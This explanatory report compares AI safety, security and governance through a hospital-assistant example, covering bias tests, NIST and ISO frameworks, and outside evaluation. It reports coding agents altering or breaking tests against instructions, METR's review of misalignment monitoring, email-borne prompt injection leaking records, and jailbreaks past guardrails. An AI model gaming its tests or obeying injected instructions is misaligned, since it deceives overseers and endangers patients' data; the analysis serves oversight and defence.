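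*OpenGameEval* (2026) found a similar gap on 84 tasks in a game engine. The success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than when only one had to. A programmer can run an agent five times and keep the best result, but a patient who asks about a dose will probably act on the first answer.

### Measuring bias

A common way to test for bias is to change only the group a person belongs to. The EQUITRIAGE study of emergency triage, for example, swapped each patient's gender and first name, which changed 43.8% of the urgency ratings from the most affected model.

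That figure may not measure bias alone. An inconsistent model can rate the same case differently on a second run, so some of the ratings might have changed without the swap. Testers can estimate how many by rerunning unaltered cases. The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias, because random variation should favour women and men about equally. DeepSeek-V3.1's tendency to rate the woman as less urgent is therefore hard to explain by chance.

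A model can become biased without anyone tampering with it. If doctors in the past took women's symptoms less seriously, a model trained on their records can learn to give those symptoms less weight.

A model can also pass the swap test and still serve one group worse. Suppose an illness usually causes chest pain in men but only tiredness in women. A model that gave the same rating for the same symptoms would pass, yet it would miss a larger share of ill women than ill men. To detect this, the hospital would have to find out which patients were ill and compare the share of emergencies the model missed in each group. The same model can pass one test and fail the other, and more data won't settle which kind of equality the hospital owes its patients.

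### Measuring harm

A simple error count treats all errors alike. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed at 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents. To distinguish such agents, they score the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, then multiply the average severity by the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule.

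The rules for the airline tasks included checking customers' identity and refunding the right amount. Newer models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Another language model judged the transcripts, so the results depend on how accurately it judged them.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can also hide how severe the violations are. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same risk score, 0.01, as one that commits severe violations in 1%. An average can likewise conceal a rare disaster, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score.

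Vrdoljak and colleagues scored 14 of their 100 programming tasks more strictly. An attempt scored zero if it did something the software's maintainers would never accept, such as causing existing tests to fail or altering those tests. Across the seven models, 80 attempts scored zero for this reason, about one in six attempts at those tasks. The instructions prohibited modifying the tests, and no attacker was involved.

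Rare failures are the hardest to measure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. If an agent completed all 130 runs of the airline tasks without a serious failure, this would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2.3%, even if the runs were independent. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody could confirm by test flights alone. Engineers therefore also study what could cause a disaster and how to prevent it.

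### Has the word "safety" grown too broad?

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses "concept creep" for the way words about harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. It came to include new settings, such as workplaces and the internet, and milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" has widened in both of these ways.

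In the engineering tradition of safety science, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally means death, injury or severe psychological damage, such as trauma. The concept of harm has widened to include new kinds of harm, especially systemic injustice and threats to humanity's existence, as well as milder harms, such as loneliness or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

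Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. A nuclear power station has well-defined boundaries and known ways of failing, whereas a chatbot can hold personal conversations with millions of people and so cause harms that engineers of older systems had little reason to consider.

Fearnley and Habli's account fits the engineering meaning of "AI safety" better than it fits the field's history. Human extinction was the original concern for many early users of the term. It is also odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, since it is an extreme case of harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli answer that the fear extends beyond death to the loss of human agency and of the ability to create value and meaning.

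One benefit of widening the meaning of "safety" is that it encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and to say which ones they have dealt with. The main drawback is that the term covers too much. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague term also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

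### Engineering terms without the engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean adopting the vocabulary of safety engineering without the discipline behind it. Their main concern is military AI, but companies use the same terms for civilian products.

One of those terms is "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The limit on acceptable risk is set first, and the safety case shows that the system stays within it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety case to set that limit. A developer that works this way can choose the standard its own product has to meet.

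They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. This can reveal faults, but testers can't show how likely or severe the resulting harm would be if they haven't specified how people will use the model.

The critique is most persuasive on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. AI has no agreed limit of this kind, so developers largely set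 their own.

The demand for a stated use is harder to meet, because people use the same general-purpose model for thousands of purposes. Khlaaf and Myers West respond by comparing AI to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. By that reasoning, engineers should assess the hospital's assistant rather than the model it runs on.

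This approach works well for dosing advice. It works less well for a fault that the model carries into every product, such as a tendency to deceive the people supervising it, because each hospital or bank would see only a small part of the problem. The approach also leaves out misuse, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that safety methods can improve tests of what models can do, but they don't class the possibility of misuse as a safety hazard in the engineering sense, so under their classification someone other than safety engineers would have to deal with it.

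### Harms without an owner

People who favour a broad definition fear that nobody will take responsibility for the harms a narrow one excludes. Fearnley and Habli cite the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that called for an "expansive" definition in 2023. Its list of harms included accidents and misuse as well as damage to democratic institutions and poor conditions for workers who help produce AI. That year, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in the journal *Science* that making AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini likewise object that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering excludes projects that belong in the field.

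The fear is more justified for some harms than for others. The journalist Reed Albergotti points out that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm but isn't responsible for preventing discrimination. Other laws and agencies cover discrimination.

Someone who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot has less protection. According to research that Fearnley and Habli cite, current laws and regulations don't define psychological harm, so it is hard to tell which products cause it or how to regulate them. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems that cause such harm, but doesn't explicitly define it either. If AI safety researchers ignored the problem, it might go largely unstudied.

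Calling something a safety problem doesn't make anyone responsible for it either. If the hospital asked its safety engineers to deal with emotional dependence, they would need help from people who understand mental health, and the authority to change how the assistant talks to patients. Without these, nobody would prevent the harm, even if it were on the safety team's list.

### Why bias is so hard to place

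Bias concerns who gets worse results, while safety in the engineering sense concerns what kind of harm follows, so the same statistical fault can be a safety problem in one product but not in another. If the hospital's assistant underrates women's symptoms, some women will get treatment too late, which is harm to health by even the narrowest definition. If the hospital sorts job applications with a similar model that underrates women's applications, nobody is physically injured, and a safety engineer could reasonably refer the problem to an employment lawyer.

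Some writers treat bias as a form of inaccuracy. Bengio and colleagues, for example, list "inaccurate and biased medical information" as an example of unreliable output. This makes some sense because, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, a perfectly accurate model would also be fair. It would make no errors that could fall more heavily on one group.

But no real triage system is perfectly accurate, so it still matters who bears its errors. The measure of accuracy can also be biased. If the hospital scores the assistant against the past decisions of doctors who underrated women's symptoms, the assistant could get a perfect score by repeating their mistakes.

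Others see bias mainly as a fairness or civil rights issue. On this view, an assistant that makes a woman wait longer because of her gender has wronged her even if she recovers fully. A safety engineer who multiplies likelihood by severity might consider a short delay acceptable, but someone concerned with equal treatment might not.

A British government discussion paper for the 2023 summit listed bias among the societal harms relevant to AI safety. Britain's AI Safety Institute also included biased outputs among "safety-relevant properties", but dropped bias from its focus when it became the AI Security Institute.

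Fearnley and Habli think problems like this belong to several fields, but that some division between them is still useful for assigning responsibility. At the hospital, testers can measure the gap between women's and men's ratings, and doctors can estimate how much harm a delay would do. Someone with authority over the assistant then has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, and explain that decision to the patients it affects.

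## AI governance: deciding, assigning and checking responsibility

Suppose the hospital's testers find that the assistant gives women a less urgent rating than men in 3% of matched cases. Someone still has to decide whether 3% is low enough to switch the assistant on, explain why, and check later whether the gap has grown. People who work in AI governance regard this as the core of their field. They rely on security and safety staff for findings and protections. Their own job is to make sure that the organisation sets a limit on risk, decides whether to deploy, names who answers for the result, and checks that people did what they agreed to do.

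Ashley Casovan runs the AI Governance Center at the IAPP, a professional association with roots in privacy. In an interview for AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Casovan said the work includes turning broad principles into concrete rules, setting up committees, and evaluating systems for bias and security risks. These evaluations overlap with AI safety and AI security. A safety researcher may run a bias test to learn how a model behaves, while a governance specialist needs the result of the same test for a decision.

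Security specialists also distinguish governance from their own work. OWASP's *General controls*, part of its AI Exchange, begins with a programme for governing AI, but acknowledges that one could argue this is outside the scope of cybersecurity. The programme has to cover "risks BY AI", such as threats to fairness and safety, as well as "risks TO AI", such as attacks.

### Inside the organisation and outside it

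The hospital's directors, managers and committees carry out its internal governance. They can set any limit they like on the assistant's errors and change it next month. Legislatures, regulators and courts carry out public governance. They make rules that the hospital can't change, and they can punish it for breaking them.

An organisation's own policies and the law can't replace each other. A hospital's policy doesn't bind another clinic or give an injured patient a right to compensation, and the law leaves out some risks that matter to an organisation. OWASP warns that many rules deal with harm to individuals and society, and gives the example that the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover the protection of company secrets. An organisation therefore can't rely on the law alone to identify that risk.

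Voluntary promises to a government fall somewhere between the two. On 29 September 2026, the heads of several technology companies signed an accord at the White House that includes outside assessment and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board. *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) calls this a good starting point but notes that the accord creates no public authority with guaranteed access to the companies or power to penalise them. If an assessor found a serious problem, no one would have to act on it.

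### The NIST framework, step by step

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. NIST published it in 2023 and is revising it. The practical half, which NIST also publishes separately as *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Under **Govern**, the organisation lists its AI systems, writes down who does what, trains staff, and plans for retiring old systems and for failures at its suppliers. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. This prevents a common evasion, in which managers treat a test result as a decision and leave the tester to take the blame.

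In **Map**, staff describe the system in its setting by recording what it is for, who will use it, which laws apply, what damage its errors could cause, the limits of its knowledge and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. They should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead, and some projects will end at this point, before anyone has designed a test.

**Measure** covers testing. Staff start with the most significant risks and must document any they can't or won't measure. They test under conditions close to real use and keep monitoring after launch. Reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness each have their own entry. The safety entry calls for evidence that the remaining risk is within the organisation's limit and that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond its knowledge.

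In **Manage**, the organisation acts on the measurements by ranking its risks, assigning people and money to them, and preparing to respond to incidents. It might recalibrate a system, limit the damage the system can do, or take it out of use.

The order is flexible, although NIST expects most organisations to start with govern and then map. Govern also applies throughout the other three, because somebody has to be responsible for each of them.

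NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be "safe", "secure and resilient", and "accountable and transparent". It should also do its intended job reliably, protect privacy, treat people fairly, and produce results that people can explain and interpret.

NIST treats reliability as the foundation for the other six characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. It lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately, so a hospital that follows the framework can't use a passed security test as evidence that the system recommends safe doses. Fairness is also listed separately, so the hospital still has to address biased triage even if its safety team considers it outside its field.

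"Accountable" is an odd item on a list of qualities a system should have, because only the people who run the system can answer to a patient's family or resign. This is why the govern function matters.

The framework's main limitation is that it sets no numerical limits. Each organisation chooses its own risk tolerance, so two hospitals could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant. The framework also gives no method for weighing one characteristic against another, such as privacy against fairness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs. NIST says that measurement gives managers a traceable basis for choosing. Managers still have to make the choice, but other people can later see what information they had.

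### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

An organisation can say it follows the NIST framework without anyone checking, but an outside auditor can test it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the standard is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control a kind of work.

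The requirements of ISO 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. According to TÜV NORD, a certification company, these cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation and performance evaluation. The operational requirements are the most concrete. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains that an organisation must regularly assess the risks of its AI systems, carry out a plan to treat those risks, and assess how the systems affect people. It must repeat these assessments after major changes and keep records. It must also monitor performance, audit itself and have its management review the results.

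According to DQS, another certification company, an accredited certifier then audits the management system in two stages, issues a certificate if the system conforms, and returns periodically. Certifiers have their own standard, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) summarises as covering their competence and impartiality.

A certificate therefore shows that an outside auditor found that the way an organisation manages its AI met the requirements. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model. OWASP points out that the standard doesn't discuss how to train models or validate them continuously. A certified hospital could still have an assistant that approves 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day, because the auditor checks whether the hospital's process for assessing such risks is sound and doesn't retest the doses.

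Auditors must also identify whether the client is a provider, developer or user of AI and confirm which activities the certificate covers, according to ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025). If the company that supplies the hospital's model is certified as a developer, its certificate doesn't cover how the hospital uses the model. BSI, Britain's national standards body, adds that the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation, and that a certificate for information security under the older ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't automatically extend to AI governance. BSI sells certification, as do several of the other companies that explain the standard, so its praise calls for some caution, but its statements about what a certificate leaves out are easier to trust because they go against its own interest.

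### The hospital assistant, from inventory to incident

**Inventory.** The assistant began as a trial that nobody ended, so the hospital first has to find out that it exists. OWASP suggests surveying staff about the AI they use, their ideas and their worries. One survey won't be enough, because a software update can add a chatbot to a product the organisation already owns, as Casovan told AdExchanger. The hospital's entry for the assistant should record the supplier, the model's version, the data it can open and the actions it can take. Houlihan, in *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, also recommends linking each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and the evidence for approving it, none of which the assistant has yet.

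**Risk assessment.** Security staff report that an email from a stranger could make the assistant send out a patient's record. Pharmacists test its advice on doses, and an auditor compares its ratings of matched cases. Before any results come in, the medical director sets a limit: the assistant may approve at most one in every 1,000 requests for a forbidden dose. Setting the limit first matters because it is easy to find a result acceptable once the launch date is near.

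The pharmacists then try 300 forbidden doses, and the assistant refuses them all. This shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%, which is ten times the limit. They would need roughly 3,000 refusals without a mistake to show that it meets the limit. Someone should also ask the team one of OWASP's questions, whether the problem needs AI at all, since an ordinary web form can book appointments.

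**Approval.** The medical director can approve the assistant with conditions. The hospital could allow it to handle booking, send every dosing question to a pharmacist until the longer test is complete, and cut off its access to patient records while it reads email. The director signs a decision that lists these conditions, the remaining risks and a review date.

**Monitoring.** The supplier may replace the model after launch, so staff repeat the earlier tests after each update. They also compare ratings for women and men every month and watch what the assistant sends out. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to switch it off without first contacting the director, and the booking desk needs a plan for working without it the next morning.

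**Incident review.** A patient takes a double dose and is admitted to a ward. The hospital keeps the conversation, the model version and the drug table as they were that day. If an intruder changed the table, security staff have to find out how. If the table was right and the model misread it, the pharmacists need better tests or a fixed calculator. Reviewers may instead find that a manager quietly restored dosing advice to shorten the queue for pharmacists, without approval from anyone with the authority to give it. In that case, better software wouldn't have helped much. Whatever the cause, the owner named in the inventory explains it to the patient.

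### Who does this work in companies

IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 respondents in 45 countries and territories. In the survey, 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance. Very few had a separate department for it, and about 39% had a committee. Most had added the work to an existing team, usually privacy or legal.

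The *AI Index*, by contrast, found that information security most often had the main responsibility. Its figures come from a 2025 survey of business leaders that Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey. The survey did not cover China.

| Team with main responsibility | IAPP, spring 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | Counted under security |
| Security | 5% | 21%, including privacy and fraud |
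| Legal | 22%, including compliance | 6% |
| Risk and compliance | Partly counted under legal | 19% |
| Ethics | 6%, including compliance | 5%, including internal audit |
| IT or engineering | 17% | 8% |
| Data | 10% | 13% |
| Separate AI governance staff | Very few departments | 17% |
| Nobody | No figure | 5% |

Much of the disagreement between the IAPP's survey and Stanford's comes from their different categories. Privacy and security combined make up 27% in the IAPP's and 21% in Stanford's, while legal, compliance, risk, ethics and internal audit combined make up about 28% and 30%. The remaining differences may reflect who answered. Casovan acknowledged to AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals introduces "a little bias", and a privacy officer is more likely than a chief engineer to work at an organization that assigns AI governance to its privacy team.

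Dedicated AI governance roles are slowly becoming more common. The *AI Index* highlights 17% growth in these roles, but its chart instead shows a rise from 14% to 17% in the share of organisations where they have the main responsibility. Over the same year, the share with no responsible team fell from 9% to 5%.

Being accountable for AI governance is also separate from doing the work. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* lists the accountable executives separately from the professionals who carry out the tasks. Schellman, a company that sells audits, surveyed 525 people involved in AI governance at larger American companies, and 37% considered the chief information officer ultimately accountable when AI goes wrong. The same officer often decides which AI to buy, and so may have to judge the results of a purchase they approved.

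Directors and executives disagree about how much clear ownership matters. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which 45% of board members, but only 22% of senior executives, put clear ownership among the top three factors in being ready for AI. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer explained the executives' view by saying that "a lot of people actually have something to do with it". He is right, but that is also why every office told the hospital's patient that another one was responsible. BSI concludes that no single model for assigning responsibility has proved best, and that a person's real authority and resources matter more than a title such as chief AI officer.

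### Keeping the checker apart from the builder

A team that has spent a year building an assistant wants to launch it, and will tend to test for faults the team has already thought of. NIST therefore calls it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it. Regular assessments should involve outside assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers. At the hospital, a pharmacist from another department might fill this role.

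Separating the checker from the builder has a drawback, because an outsider knows the system less well and depends on the builder for information. The separation can also be nominal, as when an auditor's boss runs the assistant project. The checker needs to see the evidence, report to someone who can act on it, and keep the job after delivering bad news. Events at two of the largest AI companies in late 2026 show how hard it is to meet all these conditions at once.

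Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given one outside evaluator unusual access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. It compared the six to the examiners who work inside banks, which is only partly right. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them.

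METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows what an outside check can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

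The builder and the checker reached the same conclusion for different reasons. The difference matters because good safeguards might keep working as models improve, while the protection that comes from models' limited ability disappears. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to worry about the monitoring.

The following month, Anthropic acted as its own check. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

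This is how advocates of internal governance want it to work. An executive with the authority to delay a valuable project did so because of both security and safety concerns, and publicly took responsibility. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can decide when the work is good enough for training to resume. The effect outside the company may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate doesn't cover how much safer or better protected the next model will be.

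At OpenAI, the people doing the checking were employees. On 9 October, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

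These accounts don't settle who is right, and they may overlap. A company has good security reasons to control sensitive information, and a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing sincere safety work. Either way, the case shows a weakness in relying on employees to check a company, because the company also decides what counts as misconduct. Written rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, agreed before any dispute, would protect both the company's secrets and the researchers.

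METR could publish and the researchers could object, but none of these checkers had the power to stop a company that wanted to go ahead. Vellante argues that deciding whether a system is safe needs independent oversight with enforceable authority, which a company can't create by inviting outsiders to check its work.

### Is governance only paperwork?

An organisation can produce inventories, assessments and signed approvals without making anyone safer. There is some evidence that this happens. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) reports that in its survey of 525 professionals, 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI audit, but only 27% called their governance programme fully mature. The two answers are compatible, and Schellman benefits if companies feel unprepared. Still, many respondents evidently think a programme can satisfy an auditor before it is fully mature.

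In the *AI Index* survey, the share of organisations with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% between 2024 and 2025, but the share that rated their response to AI incidents as excellent also fell, from 28% to 18%. The organisations may have faced harder incidents or rated themselves more honestly. A quarter of respondents credited their policies with reducing the number of incidents, while a fifth saw no significant effect of any kind. These are opinions, and nobody compared similar organisations with and without policies.

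Governance staff also have trouble measuring their success. The hospital can count leaked records and wrong doses, but it can't easily count the bad decisions a committee prevented. More than half of the IAPP's respondents named a lack of tangible metrics as a problem in reporting on their work.

The objection is therefore a fair description of bad governance. Governance documents should be judged by whether they can change what happens, not by how many there are. A risk assessment protects patients if the medical director can read it and withhold dosing advice, but it is just paperwork if the assistant will go live whatever it contains. Incident reviews also need the records to establish which model gave the advice and who had allowed it to.

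Some defenders of governance instead answer the objection by arguing that governance is good for business. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) calls the view that governance slows innovation increasingly outdated and suggests that governance may speed it up. In the *AI Index* survey, 19% of respondents said their policies had brought products to market faster and 16% said slower, which gives little support to either side. The business argument is also risky, because a governance team that never slows anything down is hard to distinguish from one that only fills in forms.

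### Is it the layer above the other two?

Diagrams of the field often put governance on top. Stanford HAI, for example, arranges responsible AI in three layers, with safety and security together in the second and governance, accountability and enforcement in the third. This is a reasonable picture of how decisions work, because the medical director receives findings from both safety and security and needs one process for weighing them.

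It does not describe the whole field, because it leaves out the questions that belong to governance alone. Even if the model made no mistakes and resisted every attack, the hospital would still have to decide whether it may use records that patients supplied for their treatment to improve a chatbot, whether the assistant should replace receptionists, and what the hospital would owe a patient harmed by the assistant.

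Governance also depends on security and safety, although the picture suggests that support runs in only one direction. A rule that the assistant may not open records while reading email has no force unless software enforces it. An intruder who can edit the approval log can make an unapproved system look approved. A director who relies on a weak safety test will make a poorly informed decision, even if the committee records it carefully.

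Thinking of governance as a layer can also encourage an organisation to add it last. By then the hospital would have bought the model, connected it to the records and announced it to patients, and a committee would find it awkward to ask whether a booking form would have been enough.

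## The cases for separate and for joint work

The hospital could make one team responsible for everything that might go wrong with its assistant, or it could set up separate teams for security, safety and governance, each with its own methods, budget and measure of success. There is good evidence that accidents and attacks are so different that good work on one can be useless against the other, which favors separate teams. But joint work also has good evidence behind it, because failures keep crossing from one field to another, and separate teams can each do their own job well and still leave a patient unprotected.

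### Did anyone mean it?

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. Their example of a message sent over a noisy line shows why the distinction matters even to an engineer who only wants the message to arrive unchanged.

Suppose Alice, a pharmacist, sends Bob, a nurse, the message "give 500 mg". Her computer uses a common public formula, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), to compute a checksum, S = CRC(m), from the message, m, and sends both. Bob's computer applies the same formula to the message it receives, m′, and checks whether CRC(m′) = S. If interference has changed 500 to 700, the checksums will differ, and Bob can ask for the message again. A 32-bit checksum misses a randomly garbled message only about once in 4.3 billion times.

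Now suppose Eve, who wants to hurt the patient, intercepts the message and changes 500 to 5,000. The formula is public, so Eve computes a new checksum for the altered message, and Bob's check succeeds. A longer checksum would catch more accidents but wouldn't slow Eve down. Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on the message, m, and a secret key, k. Bob has the same key and can repeat the calculation. Eve can still alter the message, but she can't produce the matching code without the key.

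An authentication code is a security tool that also detects accidental damage, but relying on it alone has drawbacks. Somebody has to distribute the keys and keep them secret, and if Bob's key is out of date, his computer will reject a correct message. The code also can't repair damage. If the line is so noisy that most messages arrive damaged, Alice needs an error-correcting code, which adds enough extra information for Bob's computer to reconstruct the original. That tool comes from the safety side, and a specialist in attackers might not think of it.

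Intent is a good basis for choosing defences in advance, since the hospital can plan for both Eve and the noisy line. It is less useful during an incident. Staff who find a doubled limit in the drug table may not know for days whether it was a typing error or sabotage, and they must restore the table at once either way. Some behaviour also falls between accident and attack. Qi and colleagues mention people who give a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite the failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. Such users mean to provoke the system but may not mean to harm anyone.

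### What needs protection, and from whom

Qi and colleagues compare the fields on intent, but also on what needs protection, the threat model, how researchers frame the problem, and who is liable when something fails.

The first of these helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research pointed out that when researchers tricked a model into explaining how to build a bomb, the instructions were naive and impractical. Such a jailbreak does little damage to the public, but if the aim is to protect the system, the guardrail has failed however poor the instructions are. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that studying the guardrail in isolation is worthwhile because it prepares developers for models whose instructions would work. Their argument is stronger now that models are much more capable.

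A similar confusion arises when people judge a safety measure by its performance against attackers. Suppose a filter stops the hospital's assistant from approving most of the dangerous doses it is asked about, but a determined attacker can get past it. The filter still protects ordinary patients who make mistakes. Qi and colleagues complain that people use successful attacks to dismiss such measures altogether, and recommend judging them separately with and without an adversary. The hospital could then keep the filter to protect against mistakes while looking for a better defense against attackers.

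They suggest that an American company that released a model with no guardrails could be liable for the harm that followed. If the company had followed best practice and a user bypassed the guardrails, the attack might break the legal link between the company and the harm. The industry also has no settled practice for resisting such attacks, so a company can argue that it did as much as anyone could expect. Although the law is uncertain, it gives companies a reason to describe a failure as an attack, so they shouldn't be the only ones who decide which it was.

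### One failure in a million

The difference in how researchers frame the problem is mathematical. Let x be an input to the system, θ everything its designers can adjust, and L(θ, x) the loss, meaning how much harm results. The two aims are then:

- Safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x) over the inputs that occur in ordinary use.
- Security: choose θ to minimise the largest L(θ, x) that an adversary can cause by choosing x.

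Qi and colleagues describe safety as risk minimisation and security as a minimax game, because in security the defender minimises the risk that an attacker maximises. They note that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times might happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it.

Suppose patients can ask the assistant ten million different questions, all equally common, and ten of them make it approve a fatal dose. The failure rate is then one in a million. If patients ask a million questions at random, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. An attacker who knows one of the ten questions can cause a failure by asking it once.

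The safety team then finds and fixes nine of the ten, which reduces the failure rate tenfold:

| | One in a million | One in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a million random questions | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a million random questions | 63% | 9.5% |
| Average wait for a failure at 1,000 questions a day | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| Success rate of an attacker who knows a question that still works | 100% | 100% |
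| Average search time for an attacker who tries 1,000 random questions a second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

This is a great improvement for patients, but it makes no difference against an attacker who knows the tenth question. It does help against an attacker who has learnt only one of the ten, who would have a 90% chance of finding it fixed. A limit of 20 questions per visitor would help more against guessing, although it would not change the failure rate. Even at the original failure rate, 20 random guesses would have had only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, unless the attacker could pose as thousands of visitors.

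Fixing the tenth question, by contrast, prevents only one accident every 27 years on average, so a safety team might reasonably do other work first, but it removes the attacker's last way in. A manager who judged both teams by the failure rate would see almost no value in the most important repair the security team could make. This is a good reason to measure the two teams' success separately, even if they share an office.

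Research follows the same pattern. According to Qi and colleagues, developers collect many requests that a model should refuse and train it to be less likely to comply, which lowers the average risk on similar requests. Security researchers tend to judge a defence as a pass or a fail, and one successful attack can largely discredit it.

Some useful tools look worthless when judged by the security standard. A watermark, for example, is a hidden pattern that marks text as the work of an AI model. It helps in the many cases where nobody is trying to hide where the text came from, but an attacker can reword the text until the pattern disappears. Qi and colleagues warn that policymakers write rules suited to cases without an attacker and then expect those rules to stop attackers too.

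The two kinds of work are more alike than the formulas suggest. Safety engineers plan for rare disasters as well as average outcomes, and security specialists consider how likely an attack is when deciding what to defend first. The more basic difference is whether an adversary is searching for inputs that make the system fail. A saboteur will look for a car's weakest sensor, which rain might blind only by chance.

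### Expertise, secrecy and older industries

The two kinds of work also need people with different skills. Safety work often requires knowledge of society and of the setting where people use the system, while security work requires practice in thinking like an attacker. American research funding has reflected this division. Qi and colleagues point out that a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such defences through a separate programme.

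Safety and security findings also need to be disclosed differently. If a pharmacist discovers that the model overlooks single-dose limits, every hospital that uses it should know immediately. A new way to make the model leak records would also be useful to thieves, so a security specialist tells the supplier first and publishes after the repair, as happened with EchoLeak. Qi and colleagues describe the same problem between governments. When American officials considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, they often found safety technology more feasible to share than security technology, because information about security could expose weaknesses in their own systems. A team that applied one disclosure rule to all its findings would either help attackers or keep other hospitals from learning about dangerous advice.

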